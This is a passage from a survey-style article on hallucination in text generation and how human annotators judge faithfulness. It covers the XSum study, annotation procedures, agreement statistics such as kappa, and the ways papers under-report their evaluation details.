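Outside translation, unfaithful output was less common in older systems. Many summarisers worked by extraction, selecting whole sentences from the article. *FEQA* (2020) describes such systems as largely faithful because they copy, and reports that factual errors become more frequent as a system's sentences overlap less with the source. Descriptions of data often came from templates with slots for names and numbers, which could make the text dull or repetitive but left few opportunities to invent anything.

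### Fluent text without support

Neural generators removed that protection. They produce text one word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next word based on the source and the words so far. Training raises the probability of the words that people wrote in the example texts. Nothing in this procedure checks the output against the source, so a generator may produce a phrase that is common in the examples even if the source doesn't support it.

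*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) demonstrated the problem by training neural systems to write reports of professional basketball games from tables of statistics. Its dataset paired about 4,900 reports by journalists with these tables. One output had the right tone, including the idiom "19 percent from deep", but had the Rockets out-rebounding the Rockets and placed a win "in front of their home crowd", which nothing in the table supported.

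To measure such errors, the researchers built a program that extracts facts from a report, such as the Miami Heat's score of 95 points, and checks them against the table. They also wrote a simple template system for comparison. On the test games, 99.3% of the template system's extracted facts were correct, against 71.8% for the best neural system. But the neural system had the higher BLEU score, 14.49 against 6.78, so a researcher who looked only at BLEU would have chosen the less accurate system.

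The 99.3% covers only the kinds of facts listed in the table, though. The template ended every report by announcing that one team would next play at home against the Dallas Mavericks and that the other would travel to play the Bulls. This must have been false for nearly every game, but the program didn't check it.

Wiseman and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to count the facts in each sentence that the table contradicted. The average was 1.48 for one version of the best system and 2.31 for a weaker one. The journalists' sentences averaged 0.70, which seems too high for professionals reporting a score. Some raters probably misread the tables or counted statements that the tables neither supported nor contradicted.

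That second possibility matters because journalists included a lot of information that wasn't in the tables. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, examined the same collection and could not match about 40% of the reports' content to the tables. In a sample of 30 reports, the most common unsupported statements were about history, such as a player's recent form, followed by statements about the upcoming schedule. A system trained on these reports learns to mention winning streaks even though the tables don't show whether a team had one.

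Wang tested this by removing the unsupported content from the training reports and retraining existing systems with the same settings. The share of correct facts rose from 74.8% to 79.9% for one system and from 87.5% to 91.5% for another. The training texts therefore caused some of the errors, but clearly not all of them. The retrained systems also wrote shorter reports, which tended to lower their BLEU scores because the references still contained unsupported content.

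News summaries had the same fault. In *Faithful to the Original*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) found fake facts in nearly 30% of the outputs of a leading neural summariser. They argued that faithfulness was "a vital prerequisite" for practical use, whereas earlier work had mostly tried to make summaries more informative. Their system extracted statements of fact from the source and made the summariser attend to these as well as to the text. They report that this cut the number of fake summaries by 80%.

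### The BBC experiment

Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from a 2020 paper in which Maynez and colleagues studied how often summarisers hallucinate. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set of XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They paired each article with its human-written summary and with summaries from four neural systems, giving 2,500 article-summary pairs.

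Three trained annotators read every pair. They marked each part of the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) or extrinsic (adding to it). They were told to ignore all other aspects of quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common.

The table gives the percentage of summaries with each fault. The last column combines the faithful summaries with the unfaithful ones that annotators unanimously judged to be true.

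| Source of the summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGEN, which can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| TCONVS2S, a convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| TRANS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| BERTS2S, a Transformer with pretraining | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not rated |

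A looser rule would have given even higher figures. The strict rule implies that about 1,531 of the 2,000 system-written summaries were hallucinated, yet 1,869 went on to the second round, in which annotators checked whether the summaries were true. Presumably a summary went on if just one annotator had marked a hallucination in it.

The figure for journalists is as high as 76.9% because of how XSum was built. BBC articles open with an introductory sentence, which XSum uses as the summary, with the rest of the article as the source. Journalists write that sentence to be read first, so it may give a full name or a date that the rest of the article never repeats. The summary then counts as unsupported.

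Nearly all the journalists' hallucinations were therefore extrinsic. Even the intrinsic ones could be true. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions both Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" adds something the article does not say, but it is correct. The researchers assumed that the human summaries were true and did not check them.

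Systems trained on such pairs learned to add material about as often as journalists do, but they did not learn to make it true. They also misrepresented the article more than twice as often as journalists did, and the collection does not explain that difference.

Maynez and colleagues argued that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write. Longer summaries very likely do contain hallucinations, but the rates may be much lower. Maynez and colleagues chose XSum partly because a system cannot do well on it by copying sentences, and copying keeps many longer summaries faithful. The figures of 73% to 79% therefore describe systems trained on an unusual dataset and should not be applied to summarisation in general.

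They also compared several automatic scores with the annotators' labels, using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. ROUGE-1, the standard metric, counts shared single words and reached only 0.197. A score based on entailment, which estimates whether one text follows from the other, reached 0.431. That is more than double ROUGE-1's correlation, but it is still moderate and far too weak for judging single summaries.

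ROUGE did badly partly because it measures how closely a summary resembles a reference, and most references are themselves unsupported. In one system's summary of the London mayoral article, the invented "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had already been elected mayor. That summary scored 45.7 on ROUGE-1, well above the best system's average of 38.4.

The researchers then used the entailment score to choose the best of the four systems' summaries for each article. Compared with the best single system, this raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% to 31.5% but lowered the ROUGE-1 score from 38.4 to 35.9. The less faithful set of summaries therefore scored higher on ROUGE, the most common metric for summaries. The researchers note that Falke and colleagues had reported a similar benefit from reranking in 2019.

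BERTS2S, a newer model, was the only one of the four to begin with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before it sees any summaries. It hallucinated least, but its rate was only 2.2 percentage points lower than PTGEN's. The gap was larger for summaries that annotators judged unfaithful but true, which made up 7.8% of BERTS2S's output and 2.6% of PTGEN's. Pretraining seems to have improved factual accuracy more than faithfulness to the article.

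Today's large language models usually summarise in response to an instruction, without specific training on the openings of BBC articles, so they are less likely to pick up the patterns in this collection. Bao and colleagues' annotators still found faithfulness errors in such models' summaries.

### Four explanations for the return

The trend study counts papers by year and by the words they contain. Several causes would produce the same curve, so the case for each depends on other evidence.

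Schmidtová and colleagues favour the explanation that hallucination became the main visible fault of generated text. The timing fits, since the warnings about basketball reports and news summaries date from 2017 and the rise begins in 2020. Mentions of hallucination also rose at about the same time, but this is weak evidence of a causal link because authors tend to use the words "faithfulness" and "hallucination" together. It is more plausible that hallucinations became easier to notice as other faults disappeared than that they became more common, since pretraining made systems slightly more faithful.

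One explanation is that fluency stopped separating good systems from bad ones. ARPA's organisers calculated an F ratio, which compares the differences between systems' average scores with the variation in each system's own scores. In 1993 it was 12.1 for fluency and 6.7 for adequacy, so fluency separated the systems more clearly. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues described all their example summaries as fluent, including the false ones. Mentions of fluency and grammaticality have since declined, and the trend study suggests that researchers may now take these qualities for granted.

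Not all of them do, since fluency was still the most common criterion in Yang and colleagues' count for 2020 to 2025. Testing this explanation would require calculating F ratios for recent evaluations, using the ratings themselves and not just the names of the criteria. Still, the improvement in fluency and the attention to hallucination look like parts of the same change. The near-perfect link that Carroll found between how well a text reads and how accurate it is no longer held, so researchers could not infer one from the other.

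Commercial products that answer questions from retrieved documents may well have sustained the renewed interest in faithfulness, but they cannot have started it. A company whose chatbot answers from its manuals needs to know whether the answers match the manuals, and benchmarks such as FACTS Grounding now test this ability. Chatbots that search for documents reached a mass public only in 2023, however, when the share of human-evaluation papers that mention hallucination had already been rising steeply for several years. How much these products contributed is unknown, because the trend study sorts papers by task, such as translation or summarisation, and not by whether the system retrieved its source.

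Finally, researchers may have renamed older criteria. Use of "adequacy" has declined while use of "faithfulness" has risen, which is consistent with authors replacing one word with the other, and ARPA's organisers made the opposite change in 1993. However, "adequacy" is mainly a translation term, so this can explain little of the rise in other tasks. Researchers may also have replaced "accuracy", a broader term, but a keyword search can't trace that switch because "accuracy" appears in 52.8% of the human-evaluation papers. Schmidtová and colleagues attribute this to authors using the word loosely for any kind of performance.

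A new name can also change what annotators judge. A team that replaces ARPA's adequacy rating with a faithfulness rating stops penalising omissions and starts penalising invented content. Invention is the typical fault of neural systems, so some of the apparent renaming may be a response to hallucination. To find out how much, someone would have to read a sample of papers from before and after 2020 and record what annotators judged, regardless of the rating's name.

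## How do people judge faithfulness, and what do studies leave out?

When a paper reports that people judged its texts for faithfulness, they may have answered a single yes-or-no question or spent half an hour checking each text. The differences are easiest to see on one example. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, explain kinds of error with a short passage about vaccines, which in simpler words reads:

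> The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak of 2014. Scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then run successful trials. They do not expect a COVID-19 vaccine this year, although trials have begun.

Suppose a system produces this summary:

> The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014. Scientists sequenced the virus's DNA before they tested the vaccine. Trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun.

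The year is wrong, because 2014 is the date of the outbreak. The source supports everything else.

### Five ways to record one error

Some studies ask annotators only whether the source supports the whole summary, so a summary with one error gets the same "no" as one that is entirely invented. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, used yes/no labels for their ease. Five annotators labeled each of its 4,000 outputs, and a majority vote decided the final label. The size of the majority adds a little detail, but it reflects how clear an error is, not how serious.

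Smaller units help more. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, recommend a yes/no judgement on each clause of a long summary. If F₁ to Fₙ are the judgements on n units, each 1 or 0, the score is

F = (F₁ + … + Fₙ) / n

The vaccine summary scores 2/3, or 67%, when the researchers judge it by sentence. If they also split the second sentence at "before", there are four units and the score rises to 75%, although the error is the same. The percentages of supported units in two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers divide the text in the same way.

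Annotators spend most of their time reading. Krishna and colleagues found that annotators judging summaries of science fiction stories took a median of 41 seconds per unit, but 116 seconds for the first few, while they were learning the story. Judgments of a random half of the units ranked the summaries in much the same order as judgments of all of them (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89). In the vaccine summary, though, checking a random half of the units would miss the only error half the time.

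**Error categories.** Pagnoni and colleagues asked annotators whether each summary sentence was supported by the article and, if not, what type of error it contained. A wrong year is a "circumstance error", a category that covers time, place and manner. If the summary named a COVID-19 vaccine as the one the FDA approved, that would be an entity error, and a claim about trials in China would be an "out of article" error.

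Sorting errors into categories helps a developer decide what to fix. On one news dataset, pretrained models made fewer errors inside single statements, but errors in how sentences connect, such as a pronoun with the wrong referent, remained a problem. Yes/no labels would have shown only the overall improvement. However, annotators agree less about categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error and 0.39 on the type of error, even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three annotators had judged to contain an error.

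Annotators can rate a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. One might give the vaccine summary a 4 because only one detail is wrong, and another a 2 because the year of approval is the main news. A rating can reflect how serious an error is, but it doesn't show what the annotator considered. Ratings are cheap to collect. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers $5 for about 20 minutes' work on five news articles with four summaries each, or 25 cents a summary. When some of the workers repeated the task a week later, their ratings changed by an average of 0.92 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale.

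Krishna and colleagues compared ratings of whole summaries with clause-by-clause judgements on the same 120 summaries. On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between annotators was 14.0 for ratings and 7.8 for clause-based scores. Part of this difference comes from how the scores are calculated, since two annotators who reject different clauses can still get the same score. The gap was also widest for the stories (18.5 against 6.8), where the ratings came from an earlier study. Still, Pagnoni and colleagues also found lower agreement with ratings in a pilot, and stopped using them.

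**Marking the unsupported words.** Here the annotator highlights "2014". In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020), the annotator also names the type of error and gives the correction, "2019". Researchers can turn such marks into a count or a yes/no label, but they can't recover the marks from a rating.

This is the most expensive of the five procedures. Three annotators each spent 20 to 30 minutes on a computer-written basketball report of about 300 words, and each report cost about US$30 in total. Of the 18 crowdworkers who tried the qualifying test, ten made no effort, four failed and one passed but did no further work, so the other three did all the annotation. They checked the reports against what happened, not against the system's data, so a lucky guess about a team's next game did not count as an error. *Generation Challenges*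 (2021) was a competition to find cheaper methods that locate the same errors.

Annotators who agree that something is wrong may still mark different words. If one highlights "2014" and another highlights "in 2014", the difference is easy to reconcile. It is harder when an error can be corrected in more than one way. "Joel Embiid led the Heat with 30 points" becomes true if either the player or the team changes, so annotators can mark either one, and Thomson and Reiter had to settle such cases by majority. In *RAGTruth* (2024), a collection of model responses with marked hallucinations, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but on only 78.8% of the marked passages.

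Annotators can also compare two summaries and choose the more faithful one. Suppose the vaccine summary, which gives the wrong year, is paired with one that gives the right year but adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source never mentions. The annotator has to decide which error is worse, and the result doesn't show that both summaries are unfaithful. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, because n systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four systems need six comparisons per article, and ten need 45.

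Comparing two texts also takes a long time, even when the answer is a single word. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who chose between two long answers based on a document. Choosing took 419 seconds. When annotators also marked passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the whole task took 455 seconds. They were judging general quality and could leave faults unmarked, so a thorough search for unsupported words would take longer. Even so, the small difference suggests that researchers who already pay people to read two texts could learn much more for little extra money.

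Some studies combine procedures. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether a model's reasoning stays true to a supplied text, annotators label each step faithful or unfaithful. For an unfaithful step, they also choose a category and explain the error in writing, and they rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

### Is ranking more reliable than rating?

Best-worst scaling gets most of the information in a full set of comparisons from far fewer questions. The annotator sees several texts at once, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the most faithful of four summaries and D the least, then A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. Each text, or each system, then gets a score between −1 and 1:

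score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

A system that annotators saw eight times, and chose as best five times and worst once, scores 0.5.

The best-known evidence for best-worst scaling concerns the emotional tone of words. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were, using both best-worst scaling and ratings. They then split each method's judgements at random into two halves and measured how well the scores from each half agreed. This split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many judgements. However, they counted one choice among four items as equal to one rating of a single item, which is reasonable for items that take a second to read but less so for summaries,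 because reading four takes much longer than reading one.

Tang and colleagues tested faithfulness directly, which they called "factual consistency". They used 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum, with summaries from the same four models. The table gives split-half reliability, where 100 is perfect.

| Procedure | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 46 | 93 |
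| Rating from 1 to 10 | 51 | 95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 88 | 90 |
| Best-worst scaling, plus a score for the size of the gap | 92 | 93 |

Best-worst scaling was clearly better than rating on CNN/DailyMail but not on XSum. Tang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the summaries in the two datasets. Most CNN/DailyMail summaries were fairly faithful, and the four models' average ratings were between 3.86 and 4.02, so annotators gave many 4s and 5s that did little to separate the systems. Having to choose a best and a worst summary made them look for small differences. The XSum summaries varied more, so ratings were enough. Each comparison included only four systems, so the exact figures could easily have been different.

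In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) found that ranking CNN/DailyMail summaries was more reliable than rating them for coherence (0.98 against 0.96) but less reliable for repetition (0.91 against 0.95). Most of the summaries had no repetition, and annotators ranking them could not record a tie, so they had to put equally good summaries in an arbitrary order.

When scores are close, either method can therefore be the better choice. Ranking helps if the summaries have small but real differences, and adds noise if they are equally good. For faithfulness, equally good summaries become more likely as more outputs contain no errors. The evidence supports using best-worst scaling to choose between systems that all make some mistakes, but not the general claim that ranking is more reliable. Ranking also can't show how often a system is unfaithful. Because a system's score depends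 on the systems it is compared with, best-worst scores from two papers that test different systems are not comparable.

### What 64 evaluations did

Schmidtová and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 61 papers. Nearly half dealt with summaries. The most common procedure was categorisation, which includes yes/no labels, with 28 evaluations. Fourteen used rating scales, 12 had evaluators mark passages, and only five compared texts in pairs.

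Researchers who study other qualities use comparisons more. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer generated texts for any quality, and found pairwise comparison in 22% of them. The difference makes sense, since picking the better of two texts doesn't measure how often a system hallucinates.

Most of the 64 evaluations checked the text against its source. Seven used outside knowledge, and Schmidtová and colleagues could not tell what the annotators in 11 evaluations had checked the text against. They also found that definitions were generally vague about whether unverifiable content counts as an error or only contradictions do.

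One definition in the survey shows how little guidance annotators can get. A text scores 0 if it has "no stuff that is not factual" and 1 "even if there is one stuff that is not correct". Gibberish also scores 1, so a system could score worse than another for bad grammar alone. The definition doesn't mention a source, so an annotator can't tell how to score a text that adds something true but unsupported.

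### What the papers leave out

Schmidtová and colleagues looked for ten key details in each evaluation. Only eight evaluations included all ten, and 14 included fewer than half. The last column of the table gives a reason each gap matters when comparing two papers.

| Detail | Missing from (of 64) | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | 41 | Whether careless or confused annotators affected the result |
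| Pay | 37 | Whether annotators could afford to take their time |
| Interface | 34 | Whether they could see and search the whole source |
| Agreement measure | 20 | Whether other annotators would have given similar labels |
| Annotators' skills | 19 | Whether they could judge specialist content |
| Guidelines | 18 | How they were supposed to treat borderline cases |
| Type of annotator | 14 | Whether they were crowdworkers, experts or the authors |
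| Number of annotators | 11 | How far one person's habits could sway the result |
| Definition | 5 | What they were looking for |
| Procedure | 2 | What the scores mean |

Twenty-seven evaluations gave no agreement figure and 20 named no agreement measure, so some apparently named a measure without giving its result. Guidelines often lacked detail even when a paper included them. Only six evaluations gave examples, although an example is the easiest way to show annotators whether to count "in 2014" as an error.

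Replications show how much the missing details can matter. Many papers have copied Wiseman and colleagues' procedure, in which crowdworkers count the errors in sentences from basketball reports. Reiter (2023), in *A bad way to measure hallucination*, compared one paper that used it with two later replications. For reports by human journalists, that paper found an average of 0.07 errors per four sentences, while the replications found 0.66 and 1.525. When the second replication team gave a sample of the texts to colleagues and students instead of crowdworkers, the figure fell to 0.0625.

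One paper reported 0.07 errors and another 1.525 for texts from the same collection of human-written reports. Reiter estimates the true figure at about 0.5, from a more careful count that used the marking method he helped to develop. He suspects that some crowdworkers were careless and that others did not know whether a wrong word, as opposed to a wrong number, counted as an error. Details of quality control and instructions would help readers judge both possibilities. Without them, a reader could conclude that the first paper's texts were some 20 times more accurate than the second's.

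Agreement figures matter most when results are close. Suppose one paper reports that 10% of its system's summaries are unfaithful and another reports 15%. The systems may really differ if the annotators in each study mostly agreed, but if they often disagreed, a new set of annotators might reverse the order. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the judgments are correct, since annotators given the same misleading instructions may agree on the wrong answer.

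The number of annotators also affects the statistics. Steen and Markert point out that "100 summaries with three judgements each" could mean three people who judged everything or 300 who judged one summary each. With three people, one annotator's fondness for a certain style affects a third of the data. Standard significance tests treat every judgement as independent, and in simulations this made them falsely find a difference between equally good systems up to eight times as often. Only 26 of the 95 summary evaluations Steen and Markert surveyed fully described who judged what.

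Earlier research and research on topics other than hallucination have the same gaps. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that just over half defined none of the qualities they evaluated. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details, and the median paper reported seven, even though any information about a detail counted. In their sample, 46% of papers reported agreement and 22% described steps to ensure quality.

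The hallucination survey has somewhat better figures, 58% and 36%, possibly because Schmidtová and colleagues began with the papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most often. Those papers probably describe their evaluations more fully than most, so reporting in the wider literature on hallucination could well be worse than the table shows.

### Why the gaps persist

Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that researchers leave out low agreement because they expect reviewers to reject the paper for it. This would explain why, of the 37 evaluations that reported agreement, 20 had high agreement, 15 medium and only two low. The same counts could also arise if careful studies are more likely both to reach high agreement and to report it. If researchers do hide low figures, the published ones make annotators look more consistent than they are. Schmidtová and colleagues ask reviewers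 not to reject a paper for low agreement if the researchers took proper care over quality, because some texts are open to more than one reading.

Researchers leave out other details for more ordinary reasons. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that such details take up space, though they fit most of their own study's details into one paragraph. Reiter suspects that some researchers care mainly about new systems and copy whatever evaluation earlier papers used. This would explain why the error-counting procedure remained popular after a better one appeared in 2020.

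Some papers still omit these details even though authors are required to report them. Since 2022, authors submitting through the reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences have had to complete the Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks what instructions researchers gave annotators, how they recruited them and how much they paid them. Schmidtová and colleagues identified 47 papers from venues where the checklist applied. Of these, 14 gave no annotation guidelines, 13 did not say who the annotators were and 31 did not mention pay.

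Papers at the International Natural Language Generation Conference, which did not require the checklist, reported such details more consistently. Seven of its eight evaluations included guidelines, compared with nine of 17 at ACL, the field's leading conference. Eight evaluations is a small sample, and a specialist conference may attract authors who care more about evaluation. There is also no figure for the same venues before 2022, so the checklist may have helped somewhat. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that reviewers need to enforce it and that more researchers might use a simpler version.

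## How far can human labels be trusted?

Researchers usually test automatic metrics and LLM judges against human labels, so mistakes in the labels make the test less accurate. The usual evidence that labels are reliable is agreement between annotators, but many papers don't report it. Agreement figures are also easy to misread, because they depend on how common errors are in the generated text and can be high even when all the annotators make the same mistake.

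### What kappa measures

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label the same 100 summaries.

| | B: faithful | B: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 85 | 5 |
| A: unfaithful | 5 | 5 |

They give the same label to 90 summaries, so their raw agreement is 90%. But each of them calls 90 of the 100 summaries faithful, and two people who did that at random, without reading anything, would also agree most of the time. Both would say "faithful" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the summaries and "unfaithful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their chance agreement would be 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the chance agreement,

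κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa is low because errors are rare. Because almost every summary here was labeled faithful, chance agreement is 82%, and the ten disagreements amount to more than half of the remaining 18 points. If the annotators had instead agreed that 45 summaries were faithful and 45 were unfaithful, and disagreed on the other ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

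The low figure reflects a real problem, not a quirk of the formula. Each annotator flagged ten summaries as unfaithful, and the other flagged only five of the same ones. The labels are therefore a much less reliable guide to which summaries are unfaithful than "90% agreement" suggests.

In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how chatbots assign disputed credit, two AI annotators agreed for 97.0% of answers on whether a claimant was acknowledged at all, but kappa was only 0.60. Both the rarity of the "erasure" label and disagreement over it lowered kappa, though the paper attributes the low value only to rarity. If both annotators used the label equally often, the two figures imply that each applied it to about 4% of answers, and that the other agreed in only about six out of ten of those cases.

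Kappa can be higher even when raw agreement is lower. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two of the researchers checked 109 claims from English biographies written by a language model. They agreed on only 88.1% of the claims, but kappa was 0.734 because the less common label was not rare. We can estimate, by the same reasoning as before, that it covered about a third of the claims.

Agreement scores are even harder to compare when papers use different coefficients. Fleiss' kappa allows for more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles ordered labels and missing ratings. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, so it falls far less when one label is rare. For the 100 summaries above, AC1 is 0.88, twice the value of kappa. A reader therefore has to know which coefficient a paper used before judging how well its annotators agreed.

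### Errors that everyone misses

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) measured how often annotators who agree with each other miss the same error. They had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit. Three annotators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, labelled every sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.85, which most researchers would take as proof of sound labels. By these labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

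The researchers then checked the summaries in two other ways. In one, three of them judged each summary and discussed every disagreement until they reached a decision, which took about ten hours in total. In the other, GPT-4 listed possible inconsistencies and three new annotators decided whether each was real. The researchers found errors in 19 summaries that the original annotators had passed, but missed errors in 11 that those annotators had caught. After merging all three sets of labels and removing GPT-4's false alarms, they considered only 37.5% of the summaries faithful. Despite their agreement, the original annotators had found only 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

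Merging labels in this way can only lower the share of faithful summaries. Some of the added errors are debatable, but not all. In one story, a woman approaches a married man, who turns her down, and his husband then calls her "Karen". The summary says the man she approached called her that. Only the annotators with GPT-4's list noticed this error, though nobody would dispute it once it was pointed out.

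The choice of annotators mattered even more than the procedure. When Subbiah and colleagues asked different groups the same yes-or-no question, Mechanical Turk workers called 97% of the summaries faithful, Upwork workers 64% and the researchers 45%. Training doesn't remove the problem. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) put their trained annotators' accuracy at about 77% individually and 89% when two agreed.

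### One bad sentence in a good summary

Some errors may survive because annotators notice them and forgive them. Take the vaccine summary from the previous section, in which only the first of three sentences is wrong. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If the sentence labels s₁ to sₘ are 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported, the strict definition takes the lowest of them:

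minimum rule: min(0, 1, 1) = 0

A more lenient annotator might go by the share of supported sentences, as the sentence-by-sentence score does:

mean rule: (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that human labels follow the mean rule more closely than the minimum rule, even in datasets that define faithfulness strictly. An annotator following the mean rule would call a summary faithful if most of it is correct.

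Most datasets record only one label per summary, with no human judgements of individual sentences. As a substitute, Zhang and colleagues had five open-weight language models (three sizes of Qwen3, plus Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) judge every sentence in four datasets. For each model, they combined the sentence judgements by the minimum rule and by the mean rule, then calculated the Pearson correlation between each result and the dataset's own labels. This correlation is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly in step.

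If the judges were flawless and the annotators strict, the minimum sentence score would match the labels perfectly and the mean would match them slightly less well. For three-sentence summaries, with 90% of all sentences supported, the paper's formula gives a correlation of about 0.95 between the mean and the labels. If the mean matches the labels at least as well as the minimum does, the annotators cannot have been strict.

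Real judges make mistakes, which distort the minimum more than the mean. If a judge wrongly marks one sentence as unfaithful in a faithful eight-sentence summary, the minimum falls from 1 to 0 but the mean falls only to 0.875. The researchers calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the mean became the better choice even with strict annotators. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and the other two collections had no limit below 50%. The researchers then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each collection by hand and found error rates between 10% and 29%, each below the relevant limit.

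The last two columns of the table give the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge.

| Collection | Texts | Sentences per text | Judges for which the mean did better | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 1,017 | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly answers to questions) | 644 | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| DiverSumm (longer summaries) | 563 | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
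| HaluEval (news summaries) | 20,000 | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

The results for AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are mixed. When the researchers replaced the judges' yes-or-no answers with probabilities, the mean led for four judges on AggreFact-CNN but only two on DiverSumm. They point out that the gap between the two rules can be small even when there is a lot of averaging. In their simulation of DiverSumm, the rules tied when 40% of the labels came from lenient annotators. A small gap also can't show that the annotators were lenient.

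HaluEval has the widest gap for the largest judge and by far the most data, but its summary labels didn't come from annotators, so it isn't evidence about them. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took news articles with existing reference summaries, prompted ChatGPT to write a false but plausible summary of each article, and used ChatGPT again to pick the most convincing attempts. The reference summaries count as faithful and the ChatGPT summaries as hallucinated. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests, which the averaging study didn't use. Zhang and colleagues describe how the summary labels were made in an appendix but still count HaluEval among their benchmarks with human labels. Their result does show that many of the reference summaries contain unsupported sentences, including hyperlinks and teasers for other articles that came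 along with the text.

The AggreFact-Other result can be doubted for a different reason. Only texts with both supported and unsupported sentences can distinguish the two rules, and just 4% of the texts in the hand-labelled sample were mixed. The researchers also had to set aside 54% of the sentences as unclear or as fragments, because the software often split these texts in the wrong places. When a judge flags a meaningless fragment, the minimum looks bad for reasons unrelated to the annotators. As a check, Zhang and colleagues tried a third rule, which passes a text if any single sentence is supported. That rule is not a sensible test of faithfulness, but for two of the five judges it matched the AggreFact-Other labels better than the mean did. False alarms probably explain at least part of the result.

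The check on the judges is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They state that the whole confidence interval for each judge's error rate lies below the limit, but in their table, all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN and three of the five for AggreFact-Other extend above it.

The manual audit is more persuasive than the correlations. Zhang and colleagues selected texts labelled "faithful" in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% of the texts labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 7% in DiverSumm, 14% in HaluEval and 40% in AggreFact-Other. One of the researchers reviewed up to 25 from each collection and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Without HaluEval, the count is 37 of 51. According to one summary, a football team won consecutive matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom.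 In that summary's dataset, the "faithful" label required a perfect consistency score from every annotator, so none of them had marked it down for the error.

The reviewer labeled only the sentences that every judge had flagged, and so could guess that something was wrong with them. On the other hand, the audit could not catch an error if even one judge had missed it, and judges do miss errors. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the researchers found 28% of summaries to be mixed, while the judges found an average of 14% to be mixed over the whole collection.

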